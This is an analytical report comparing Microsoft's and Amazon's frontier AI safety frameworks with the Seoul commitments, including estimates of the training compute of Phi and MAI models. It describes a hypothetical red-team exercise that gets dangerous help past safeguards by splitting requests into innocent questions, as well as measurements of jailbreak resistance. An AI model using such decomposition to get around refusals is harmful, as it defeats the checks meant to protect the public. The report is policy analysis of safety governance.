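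| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with some scientific training working on a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to a person of low to medium skill attempting a highly disruptive or destructive attack | Completes general tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
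| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to attack hardened targets in new and effective ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly speeding it up |

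Under the weapons scale, Microsoft may release a model that gives someone with a relevant doctorate "some assistance" with a known weapon. Such a release is easier to defend if the expert could have managed without the model. If the model gave "meaningful uplift" to someone with only a general scientific education, Microsoft would have to add safeguards before releasing it.

Microsoft doesn't say how much uplift counts as meaningful. Suppose evaluators run a trial in which 4 of 40 science graduates complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons task without the model, and 8 of 40 complete it with the model. The success rate has doubled, but four in five people with the model still fail. One evaluator might call that meaningful uplift and rate the model high, while another might call it some assistance and rate it medium. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds that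 someone can check, and Microsoft's are difficult to check in borderline cases. The Midas Project described the thresholds of every company it reviewed, including Microsoft, as vague.

Microsoft says it uses words instead of numbers because the understanding of frontier risk is still developing and words allow more flexibility across different models. The autonomy scale comes closest to using numbers because it refers to how long a task would take a person.

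### One model on the autonomy scale

For example, a Microsoft model that went well beyond existing ones in software engineering would move on to the deeper assessment. If the most it could do on its own were to fix a small bug that would take an engineer 40 minutes, it would rate low.

The evaluators then give the model a command line, a search tool and a second copy of itself to check its work. With these, it builds a small data-processing program that would take an engineer about four hours. But when an evaluator renames a database halfway through, the program fails and the model can't recover until a person steps in. This matches the description of medium.

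After further fine-tuning, the model completes a project that would take a person three days. This time it detects that the database was renamed and repairs its own code. Microsoft would rate the model "high" because the assessment is meant to measure the most a model can do. To be rated "critical," the model would have to run the entire AI research and development process without people and at far lower cost.

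Most real results would be harder to classify. Microsoft doesn't say how often a model must succeed before it "can" complete a task. A model might finish ten-hour tasks in six attempts out of ten, and ten hours is more than a few hours but less than several days. The gap between high and critical is also wide. A model that could carry out a three-month project but not the full research process would rate high, the same as one that could manage only three-day projects.

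### Safeguards and the decision to release

The hypothetical model needs stronger safeguards before release because of its high rating. Microsoft must protect it from insiders and most criminal hacking groups. The company would encrypt the model's weights, limit who can access them, and have a red team try to steal them. It could reduce misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and releasing it first to a small group of trusted users.

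Microsoft specifies less for models with a critical rating. It writes that suitable security "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits would slow down a thief trying to copy them. Microsoft also says that these practices need further work before they can protect such models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes this as a common pattern, in which companies commit to developing safeguards without specifying them in advance.

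Once the safeguards are in place, evaluators rate the model again, and the new rating must be low or medium. The Seoul text let companies decide how much risk may remain after safeguards, and Microsoft publicly sets that limit on the same scale it uses to rate the model before safeguards.

This works well for weapons, since a model that refuses to answer questions about them meets the definition of "low". It is less suited to the hypothetical autonomous model, which can still complete a three-day project even with filters. Microsoft could remove some of the model's tools or require a person to approve its work every few hours. The product would then behave more like a medium-rated one, but Microsoft doesn't say whether that would lower the rating.

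If Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce a risk, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until safeguards improve. Otherwise, the results go to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, with a recommendation to release the model. The recommendation must include reasons to believe that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's added benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The executives make the final decision and also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do. Microsoft doesn't name the executives or say whether they also have an interest in selling the product. Its internal auditors and board oversee the process, but the framework gives nobody outside the company the power to block a release.

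### How it compares with the Seoul text

The next table sets the framework against the eight paragraphs of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

| Seoul paragraph | What Microsoft's framework contains | How fully it answers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Tests before, during and after release | Well, except for models that only match the frontier |
| II. Set thresholds | Four levels for each of three dangers, with little explanation | Partly |
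| III. Explain safeguards | Examples for high-risk models and an outline for critical ones | Mostly |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold | A second rating after safeguards and a promise to pause | Well |
| V. Keep investing | Joint work with industry and governments, and a review of the framework every six months | In general terms |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Named roles for executives, auditors and the board, but no budget or staffing | Mostly |
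| VII. Be open with the public and governments | Public information on each model's abilities and rating, but no stated plan for giving governments more detail | Partly |
| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | Outside experts advised on the list of dangers and may help with tests, but have no stated role in checking compliance | Partly |

The promise to pause is the closest match to the Seoul commitments. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for such major steps, whereas Microsoft writes that it "will pause". The pause covers both development and release, as Seoul requires. Microsoft still decides for itself when it has failed to reduce a risk "sufficiently", but the second rating partly defines that word, since any risk rated above medium is too high.

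Microsoft's framework is weakest on Paragraph II, in which companies agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds. Microsoft explains only why it describes its thresholds in words. It doesn't say why its ordinary rules are enough for releasing a model that does a few hours of work unaided, while one that does several days of work needs more safeguards. Microsoft consulted outside experts on which dangers to cover, but it doesn't say who they were, whether they helped set the thresholds or whether the US government had any input.

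The Seoul commitments also call for "specific examples of situations" in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. Microsoft comes closest to providing these in its cyberattack table, which mentions finding chains of previously unknown software flaws and writing complex malware. For weapons and autonomy, the framework describes only kinds of people and tasks. Microsoft could have added a case in which a chemistry graduate uses the model to get past a particular step in making a nerve agent, and explained why that help would be intolerable.

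A few paragraphs would have filled these gaps, which suggests that Microsoft didn't work through the Seoul text line by line. In other places the framework goes further than the commitments, which don't mention a compute trigger, a fixed schedule of repeat tests or an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. Microsoft seems to have used the commitments as a general brief and filled in the details with its own way of governing products.

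### The link to the existing programme

A model rated low or medium for all three dangers goes back to responsible-AI review, where most of Microsoft's AI governance takes place. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted under a voluntary international reporting scheme, describes this work. Teams with "sensitive uses", which could affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and take extra steps.

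Much of the testing at this stage is automated. One AI model plays a hostile user and tries to get harmful content out of the product, and a second model judges the exchange using instructions that human experts wrote. Staff compare the second model's labels with human ones and adjust the instructions.

Suppose a model rates medium for cyberattacks and a team wants to use it to sort job applications. The cyberattack rating is almost no help in judging whether the product would treat applicants fairly. The responsible-AI review is designed to assess fairness, and Microsoft would require it even for a model with a high rating.

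Microsoft's responsible-AI reviews already covered partner models before the framework appeared. Hutson and Crampton (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that Microsoft's review and red-teaming in 2024 included every Phi release and every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The framework added a public method for identifying Microsoft's most capable models and a public level of danger at which the ordinary rules were no longer enough.

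### A deadline document or a deliberate design?

Microsoft doesn't say who wrote the framework, but the text suggests it was a governance office rather than a team about to release a particular model. Executives from the governance programme decide on releases, and the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the company's practices. Crampton, who holds that post, also led Microsoft's delegation to Paris. The framework contains no test results, which a team with a frontier model nearly ready would probably have had, though it might have kept them private until the launch.

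The document also shows signs of hurried editing. Besides the bracketed date, a passage about security appears twice on the same page. In a sentence about safeguards, Microsoft commits to keeping a model's risk "at lor medium". In two of the three threshold tables, the column heading is cut off at "Capability thresh". A fixed deadline would explain these errors, but they are evidence only about the final edit. Microsoft could have spent months agreeing on the thresholds and then rushed the layout.

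Microsoft presents the design as deliberate and calls it "targeted and proportional". It develops and uses many models, and builds a lot of them to be fast and cheap. Fine-tuning each one for weapons tasks and hiring specialists to examine the answers would use scarce expertise on models that are unlikely to be dangerous. On this view, it makes sense to screen models first and send low-risk ones back to the existing review process.

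Other evidence supports this reply. The Frontier Model Forum says that experts have refined this type of document considerably since Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, so Microsoft had existing structures to work from when preparing its framework for Paris. Microsoft also kept the three threshold tables when it revised the framework in 2026, which would be surprising if it had written them only to fill a gap. Even *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compares AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, says the companies' low scores may be natural in such a young field.

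Proportionality is a good reason to screen models and reuse the existing review. It doesn't explain why Microsoft left out the names of its tests or its reasons for the thresholds, which would be useful however few models the framework covered. Most plausibly, Microsoft chose the overall design deliberately but lacked the time to provide more detail or was unwilling to disclose it.

The scope rule also made the deadline easier to meet. Because the framework applies only once a model qualifies, Microsoft could publish it without testing any model first. The rule is consistent both with a company that wanted only to keep its promise and with one that was planning its own frontier model.

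## Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon opens its framework with one of its leadership principles, "Success and Scale Bring Broad Responsibility". Two sentences later, it refers to the Seoul commitments, presenting the framework as "Consistent with Amazon's endorsement of the Korea Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

This is a weaker claim than Microsoft's "genesis", because a document can be consistent with a promise that had no part in producing it. "Endorsement" also sounds detached for a company that had itself agreed to the commitments. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, used the same word in a May 2024 statement that appears in AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (2024), but he also spoke of companies "honoring their global commitments", which treats the Seoul commitments as promises to be kept.

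Amazon staff repeated the phrase later in 2025 in *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety*, a post on the company's research website, Amazon Science, this time applying it to the publication of the framework. Amazon had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, so this wording comes closer to a claim that the company kept its word.

The framework's content connects it to the Seoul commitments more firmly than its wording does. Amazon links to the commitments in its first footnote. It also describes the framework's core as a promise not to deploy its own frontier models that exceed a threshold without appropriate safeguards, which covers most of the Seoul commitments.

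### An undated document

The framework is undated. Its PDF filename includes "2-7-final-2-9", which probably means that Amazon finished a draft on 7 February 2025 and changed it on 9 February. Amazon later wrote that it released the framework at the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February. Both clues are consistent with publication that day or very shortly afterwards, but neither establishes the exact day. METR (2025) included the framework in a comparison in March, so it was out by then.

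There is no sign of a press release or blog post from Amazon that February. The company put the PDF on its research website, and Amazon's *The 10 most viewed publications of 2025* (2025) lists it beside papers on warehouse robots and software verification. The quiet, last-minute release is weak evidence that Amazon was meeting a deadline rather than preparing customers for a powerful new model.

The drafting must have begun earlier, because Amazon thanks the nonprofit METR for feedback "during the development" of the framework. Amazon doesn't say what METR recommended or whether it took the advice. The thanks don't imply that METR approved of the framework. METR lists it in its online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but warns that a listing isn't an endorsement. In an October 2025 report under the G7's Hiroshima process, Amazon wrote that METR had later helped to evaluate Nova Premier's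 ability to automate AI research.

### The three thresholds

Amazon sets one "Critical Capability Threshold" for each of three dangers.

| Danger | A model reaches the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Weapons | gives "expert-level, interactive instruction that provides material uplift", enough to "enable a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" |
| Cyberattack | gives material uplift that would let a "moderately skilled actor" find valuable new software flaws and "automate the development and exploitation of such vulnerabilities" |
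| Automated AI research | could take the place of human researchers, "fully automating the research, development, and deployment of frontier models", where those models "will pose severe risk", such as faster development of enhanced CBRN weapons and cyberattack methods |

As with weapons, the uplift in a cyberattack must go beyond published research and existing tools.

The weapons threshold is high because a model must enable a non-expert to both produce and use the weapon, and to do so reliably. A model that improved novices' chances but still left most of them failing would not meet the reliability requirement. A model that helped a trained virologist make a pathogen more dangerous would also fall outside the definition, however much it helped, unless it could do the same for a novice.

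Amazon's example of a moderately skilled attacker is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. To qualify, a model must help this person both find new software flaws and automate attacks that exploit them. On a literal reading, a model that only automated attacks on known flaws would not qualify, even if many organizations had not fixed those flaws.

Of Amazon's thresholds, the one for AI research is the furthest from what a model could do by taking on parts of the work. A model that did nine-tenths of a laboratory's research would still not meet it, because it would not have replaced the researchers. Amazon is mainly worried that faster research could lead to further models that make it easier to build weapons and carry out cyberattacks. It sets no separate threshold for a model that evades human control, although governments included evading human oversight in their examples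 of severe risk at the end of the Seoul summit.

### What each test measures

Amazon first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to look for the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and runs a "safeguards evaluation" to judge whether they are adequate. Amazon cites a Frontier Model Forum brief for this second test.

A single test of the finished product could mislead the evaluators. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have been trained to withhold it. In the second case, the danger returns as soon as someone gets around the refusal. Testing the model's full capabilities without safeguards first shows how much safety depends on those safeguards.

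Amazon lists three methods for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold: automated benchmarks, red-teaming by specialists, and uplift studies. It expects that a single evaluation will usually not be enough. It doesn't say what happens when the methods give conflicting results, for example when a model scores very well on a biology benchmark but barely helps the people in an uplift study.

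Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI*, an undated article about the company's safety staff, describes how Amazon usually tests its models. Automated benchmarks come first, and a worryingly high score triggers human review. Outside experts then judge whether the model has crossed a safety boundary. Tong Wang, an Amazon scientist who works on these tests, says that false positives and false negatives "both have costs". A false positive can delay a harmless model, while a false negative can lead Amazon to release a dangerous one. The framework doesn't give the benchmark scores that trigger a review, so outsiders can't tell which kind of error Amazon is more willing to risk.

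Amazon evaluates its models during training, before deployment, and before any major update that could meaningfully improve a deployed model's abilities. It has no fixed schedule for retesting. The framework would not require Amazon to retest an old model if customers made it much more capable by connecting it to new tools.

### One model, from test to launch

An Amazon model that is unusually good at biology might, for example, go through the process as follows. During training, it scores as well as working virologists on a private set of questions about failed experiments, and outside specialists find its answers alarmingly complete. Amazon then commissions an uplift study in which 60 people with no laboratory training attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as making and releasing a pathogen. One of the 30 people with only the internet succeeds, compared with 24 of the 30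 who also have the model. The evaluators conclude that the model has reached the weapons threshold.

They must now report this to Amazon's senior leadership, including the senior vice president for the team that developed the model, the Chief Security Officer, and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the plan for safeguards, including how Amazon will know that they work, and must approve the safeguards before deployment.

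The development team trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds filters that check both prompts and replies, and makes the refusals harder for customers to undo through fine-tuning. Security staff tighten access to the weights. Amazon could also remove dangerous material from the training data, but Chentao Ye, another Amazon scientist, explains in *Building trust into AI* that a model that has never encountered a harmful concept may not recognize it as sensitive, which weakens later guardrails.

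Red-teamers now try to get dangerous help from the protected model. In the first round they succeed by breaking the work into innocent-looking questions. Amazon can't deploy the model yet, because the safeguards don't meet the framework's one example of adequate protection, "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". The team adds a filter that examines whole conversations, and in the next round the red-teamers get only scattered fragments. Senior leaders review this result as part of a "go/no-go decision".

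If they approve the launch, Amazon promises to publish information about the evaluation in the model's documentation. It makes no such promise about a model it holds back, so the public might never learn that the framework had stopped a release.

The reporting duty is also narrow. If 12 of the 30 people had succeeded with the model, the evaluators might have decided that this was not "reliable" and so had no duty to send the special report, even though senior leaders would want to know about such a result. Staff would still review the results during the launch process. Evaluators can report to the Chief Security Officer and the lawyers as well as the executive whose team built the model, but Amazon doesn't say who else counts as senior leadership or whether one objection is enough to stop a launch.

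Wang's team is exploring "specialized access with heavy monitoring" for legitimate researchers who need information unavailable in the public version. The team would attach a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour without retraining it. Amazon already does this for some content policies, but Wang calls its use for weapons-related topics an open research area. The framework doesn't specify whether a less restricted version would need its own safeguards evaluation.

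### Not deploying and not developing

In Seoul, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. AWSInsider summed this up as a pledge to "kill development" of dangerous systems. Amazon's framework includes only the promise not to deploy. If safeguards fall short, Amazon writes, "we will not deploy the model" until it has found and applied better ones. Amazon says the framework will guide "model development and launch decisions", but never says that a test result would make it stop training.

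If the biology model reached the weapons threshold halfway through training and Amazon could find no adequate safeguards, the Seoul text would require the company to stop developing it. Amazon's own framework would allow the company to finish the training, keep the weights and continue improving the model, provided it didn't deploy it.

Withholding a model from customers is enough to keep them from misusing it, but it doesn't stop a thief from stealing poorly secured weights. Amazon promises extra security for any model that reaches a threshold, but the only consequence it names if that security proves inadequate is a halt to deployment.

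The gap is wider for automated AI research, because the developer could do the dangerous work itself. In its overview, Amazon says that a model above a threshold won't be "publicly deployed" without safeguards. Elsewhere it writes only "deploy", so it is unclear whether the framework covers internal use. If it doesn't, Amazon could use such a model to design its successors and still comply.

Amazon could defend the narrower promise by pointing out that teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is itself development, so a developer that stopped all work at the threshold could never make the model safe. But the Seoul text already allows for this, since the complete stop applies only "in the extreme". Amazon might also reply that its agreement to the Seoul commitments still stands and that the framework didn't need to repeat every word. However, each company agreed at Seoul to set out "explicit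 processes" for a model that reaches a threshold, and Amazon describes none for halting its training. Most of the frameworks that METR compared include conditions for halting development.

### Measured against the Seoul text

The rest of the framework follows *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* more closely in some places than in others.

| Seoul paragraph | What Amazon's framework contains | How fully it answers |
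|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Tests during training, before release and before major updates | Well |
| II. Set thresholds | One threshold for each of three dangers, with brief reasons for covering them | Partly |
| III. Explain safeguards | Five kinds of safety measure and a long account of security | Mostly |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold | A report, a review, a second test and a halt to deployment, but no halt to development | Partly |
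| V. Keep investing | Research grants, university partnerships, bug bounties and a review of the framework at least once a year | Well |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Named recipients for reports and a place in the company-wide governance programme, but no budget or staffing | Mostly |
| VII. Be open with the public and governments | Information on evaluations at each launch, but no stated plan for giving governments confidential results | Partly |
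| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | METR's feedback on the draft, and outside firms and academics as red-teamers, but nobody to check compliance | Partly |

Paragraph II requires an explanation of how thresholds were chosen, but Amazon doesn't give one. It doesn't say why it uses a moderately skilled hacker as the test case, when a complete beginner or a professional would give a different threshold. It also doesn't describe a specific situation in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. Amazon promises to work with governments on updating the thresholds, but it doesn't say whether the US government had input into the first ones.

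The standard for releasing a model above a threshold is just as loose. Safeguards must be "appropriate" and "adequately mitigate" the risk, and Amazon decides whether they do. This vagueness was normal for these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

### Three pages of cloud security

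The most detailed part of the framework describes Amazon's existing security practices, which have little to do with thresholds and take up the last three of its eight pages and part of the fourth. Staff must log in with a hardware token at least once a day, and AWS keeps records of physical access to its data centres for at least ten years. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that nobody can log in to the main system board. It also runs a network of decoy computers, called MadPot, to study attackers.

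This material is relevant to the Seoul commitments because paragraph III calls for "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Amazon also has good reason to describe its security practices, since its business includes storing customers' confidential data. But almost all of the material would apply equally to a bank's customer records. Amazon calls these practices a "baseline" and says it is still designing more advanced security for models at its thresholds. The framework therefore describes in detail how Amazon protected its systems in early 2025, but gives very little information about what it would add for a model that could help build a weapon.

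Amazon's 2023 answer to the British government was also strong on data-centre security. Reusing established security material would have saved time before a deadline, but it would also have appealed to a cloud company that sells security, so the appendix doesn't prove that Amazon was in a hurry.

### Three differences from Microsoft's framework

Amazon sets a single threshold for each danger, while Microsoft uses four ratings. This gives evaluators one question to answer and prevents executives from arguing over the difference between medium and high, but it also means the framework requires no extra safeguards until a model reaches a very demanding level. Microsoft would rate a model that could do several days of work on its own as high and require further safeguards. Amazon's threshold for AI research is closer to Microsoft's critical rating, so Amazon could sell the same model with only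 its usual safeguards. Microsoft's safeguards must also bring the rating down to low or medium, while Amazon's framework has no lower level that safeguards must reach.

Microsoft also screens any model that takes more than 10^26 FLOP to pre-train. Amazon has no compute trigger and doesn't define "frontier model". If Amazon announced a new model trained with three times that much compute, outsiders would know that Microsoft's rule would cover such a model but couldn't be sure that Amazon's framework did. One advantage of having no compute threshold is that Amazon can test a small, efficient model that a compute rule would miss. In its October 2025 report, Amazon wrote that it used the framework to classify risks in its Nova models. Amazon made that decision itself, and the framework gives nobody else a way to question it.

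The third difference is scope. Microsoft leaves some doubt about whether its framework covers OpenAI's models, but Amazon limits its framework to frontier models "developed by Amazon", which excludes every partner model on Bedrock. Amazon could sell a partner model that exceeded all three of its thresholds without breaking any promise in the framework.

Amazon's framework applied only to its own models, which could matter because Amazon also sold models through Bedrock that it believed were easier to misuse. The company PRISM Eval measured how many increasingly sophisticated attempts it took to get a harmful answer from models on Bedrock, on topics including weapons, violent crime and hate. Amazon Science reported averages of 43 attempts for Nova Premier, 9.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and 6.5 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Amazon had an interest in publishing a comparison that favoured its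 own model, and the test measured how well the models resisted manipulation, not how much their answers would help an attacker.

Anthropic and Meta each have a safety framework, so they have at least promised to test these models themselves. Amazon also helps by looking for fraud and abuse across all of AWS. The exclusion would matter most for a powerful model from a developer with no framework, because neither the developer nor Amazon would have publicly promised to test it.

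The framework's limit to Amazon's own models doesn't show whether Nova or the Seoul promise led the company to write it. A company thinking mainly of its in-house models would choose this scope, but so could a company writing only to keep its Seoul promise, because the signatories made their commitments about "their frontier AI models and systems". Amazon also had a commercial reason to avoid setting safety conditions for the developers whose models it sells.

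## Microsoft's own models: Phi and MAI

If an in-house model prompted Microsoft's framework, that model should have been close to release in February 2025 and strong enough to need thresholds. Microsoft was training two families of language models at the time. Its researchers built the small Phi models, and a newer division, Microsoft AI, was working on larger ones that it later released as MAI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined to lead the division in March 2024.

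The Phi models were far too small to reach the framework's compute trigger of 10^26 FLOP. It is harder to say how close Microsoft's unreleased work came, because most of the public evidence is press reports and models released later.

### Phi stayed small

Phi-4 was the newest Phi model when Microsoft published its framework. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), released that December, it has 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft pre-trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. That gives:

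6 × (14 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The 10^26 FLOP trigger is about 120 times higher than Phi-4's estimated training compute. Microsoft could have made the model ten times larger and trained it on ten times as much text without reaching the trigger. The formula is only an approximation, but even an error of several times wouldn't change the result.

Earlier Phi models used even less compute. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports that Phi-3-mini had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. *Telecom Language Models* (2024) reports that Phi-2 was trained for 14 days on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. The cluster of 15,000 newer chips that Microsoft later used for MAI would reach the same number of chip-hours in about two hours.

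Training compute could understate what these models can do, because the Phi researchers aimed to get more out of each token with carefully written and synthetic text. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in a later revision, reports that Phi-4 matched models of more than 70 billion parameters on tests of mathematics and coding. But training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 10 trillion tokens would have taken only 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twenty-fourth of the trigger.

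The survey dates the launch of Phi-4-mini to February 2025, the same month as Microsoft's framework. The model has only 3.8 billion parameters, and Microsoft designed it to run on phones and other small devices. The ordinary responsible-AI review already covered every Phi release, so Phi-4-mini gave Microsoft no reason to write thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. The Phi line has stayed small since then. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from March 2026 with 15 billion parameters.

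### The large model reported in 2024

MAI is a more plausible reason for the framework. According to Verdict's *will Microsoft's AI investment pay off?*, the technology news site The Information reported on 6 May 2024 that Microsoft was training MAI-1, a model with about 500 billion parameters, under Suleyman. The Information relied on unnamed people familiar with the work. If the report was right, Microsoft was already developing a much larger model when it agreed to the Seoul commitments fifteen days later.

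A model of that size could have come close to the trigger. If MAI-1 used all 500 billion parameters for every token, training would have reached 10^26 FLOP after about 33 trillion tokens. With the 10 trillion tokens used to train Phi-4, it would have reached 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30% of the trigger. The total would be lower for a mixture-of-experts model, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token and the formula counts only those. Verdict doesn't say which design Microsoft had chosen.

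Jeff Watkins, an executive at the software company xDesign, told Verdict that Microsoft might want its own model because regulators were examining its investment in OpenAI, and because a company of its size wouldn't want to depend on another company for AI. Both reasons would favour training a model close to the frontier, since a much weaker one couldn't replace OpenAI's.

### MAI-1-preview

Microsoft AI first released a large model of its own on 28 August 2025, more than six months after the framework. It announced MAI-1-preview in *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025), alongside a speech model, MAI-Voice-1. TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI* (2025) described MAI-1-preview as Microsoft's first foundation model built in-house from start to finish. It is unclear whether MAI-1-preview is the model The Information had reported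 on or a successor.

MAI-1-preview has a mixture-of-experts design, and Microsoft AI trained it on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The number of chips isn't enough to work out the training compute, but it does show how long the cluster would have needed to reach the trigger. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second at most, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for a large training run:

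15,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^18) ≈ 1.67 × 10^7 seconds, or about 193 days

Reaching the trigger would take 257 days at 30% of the peak and 154 days at 50%. Counting back 193 days from the launch gives 16 February 2025. To reach the trigger, Microsoft AI would have had to start pre-training around the time the framework came out and keep the whole cluster running until the launch. It would have had to start even earlier because it used the same chips for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer well.

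If MAI-1-preview did cross 10^26 FLOP, Microsoft was probably preparing or running its training while staff finished the framework, which would make it harder to argue that the models had nothing to do with the document. But the model more likely fell well short. Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* reported that Microsoft had built it to be cost-effective, and contrasted its 15,000 chips with the more than 100,000 that xAI had used for Grok. With 100,000 chips, the calculation above gives 29 days instead of 193.

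MAI-1-preview's results don't suggest a frontier model either. It ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. TechSpot listed models from six developers ahead of it. A single ranking based on people's preferences is little evidence of what a model can do with weapons or hacking, but it would be surprising if a model that ranked 13th were far beyond the frontier.

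### What the contract with OpenAI allowed

Microsoft also had less freedom to build such a model than its size would suggest. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes six years in which OpenAI developed frontier models and Microsoft deployed them. This division was partly contractual. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the original 2019 partnership barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities, or AGI) and capped the compute, measured in FLOP, that it could use to train a model.

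The two companies lifted these limits after the framework was published. The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence* dates the new agreement to October 2025. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, extended its access to OpenAI's intellectual property to 2032, and converted its rights to a share of OpenAI's profits into a 27% stake. Inc. Russia dates the change to November. Suleyman said at a conference in June 2026 that Microsoft had been formally free to pursue superintelligence for about six months, which is too imprecise to establish the month.

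When Microsoft published its rules for very capable models in February 2025, its contract still restricted it from building the most ambitious ones. How much this matters depends on the size of the cap, which Inc. Russia doesn't give. If the cap was below 10^26 FLOP, Microsoft would have had to change the contract before training a model large enough to trigger its own compute rule, whereas under a higher cap it could have trained one at any time. Both accounts of the contract are second-hand, and a ban on AGI research needn't have prevented Microsoft from matching the frontier models already on sale.

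### The case for the models, and the reply

The best argument that MAI prompted the framework is that Microsoft was developing a large model before, during and after the drafting. The Information reported on MAI-1 in May 2024, and MAI-1-preview followed fifteen months later. In its October 2023 response to the British government, Microsoft had already mentioned highly capable models that it might train itself.

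The framework's scope rule also fits this account, because it requires screening any model that a team is optimizing for frontier capabilities, even if the model turns out to be mediocre. A company with only Phi models would have had little use for that provision, but it was directly relevant to MAI. Suleyman told Semafor in August 2025 that Microsoft had to "have the in-house expertise to create the strongest models in the world". If he was already aiming for that in 2024, the framework applied to his division's work from the day it came out, regardless of what the contract eventually allowed.

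A company also has good reason to publish its framework well before a launch, because staff have to run the screening during pre-training and so need the rules months before customers see the model. On this view, a six-month gap between the framework and MAI-1-preview is about what one would expect from a careful company.

But none of this explains the date. A training run that might begin in early 2025 and end in August gives a company no reason to choose 8 February over 8 January or 8 April. Microsoft had no large model to launch that month, and the framework's reference to the Seoul commitments shows that the company had the Paris summit in mind. Microsoft also had Suleyman's team and the reported MAI-1 project for most of 2024 but published no thresholds in that time.

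Microsoft's wording also supports the reply. The company calls the framework a "monitoring function" that tracks "the emergence of new and advanced AI model capabilities". That suits a company preparing for models it doesn't have yet, whether it plans to train them itself or to monitor the field. Suleyman's remark to Semafor came six months after the framework was published, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters had been told.

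MAI is therefore a reasonable explanation for parts of the framework's content, particularly its focus on models in training and its inclusion of models meant to reach the frontier, whether or not they do, but it does little to explain the month of publication. Showing a firmer link would require evidence that the drafters and the MAI team worked together, such as an internal schedule that tied the framework to a training run, and none is public.

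### The later MAI models

Microsoft AI released far more models after the contract changed. Microsoft revised the framework's scope in February 2026, so the original trigger is only a point of comparison for the 2026 models.

| Date | In-house models | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | MAI-1-preview, MAI-Voice-1 | About 15,000 H100 chips for MAI-1-preview |
| October 2025 | MAI-Vision-1 | Microsoft named it publicly but published few details |
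| June 2026 | Seven models, led by MAI-Thinking-1 | 35 billion active parameters out of about 1 trillion |
| 15 October 2026 | MAI-Base-2, pre-training complete | 80 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion |
| 17 November 2026 | Seven more, including MAI Code 2 and MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Microsoft AI claims near-frontier quality at a much lower price |

The seven models of June 2026 included tools for coding, images, transcription and speech, which Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026) lists in full. MAI-Thinking-1 was the first reasoning model that Microsoft AI built from scratch, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), contains the numbers that are missing for MAI-1-preview. The model has 34.7 billion active parameters, and the team trained it on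 30 trillion tokens and then on another 3.55 trillion in a "mid-training" stage:

6 × (34.7 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

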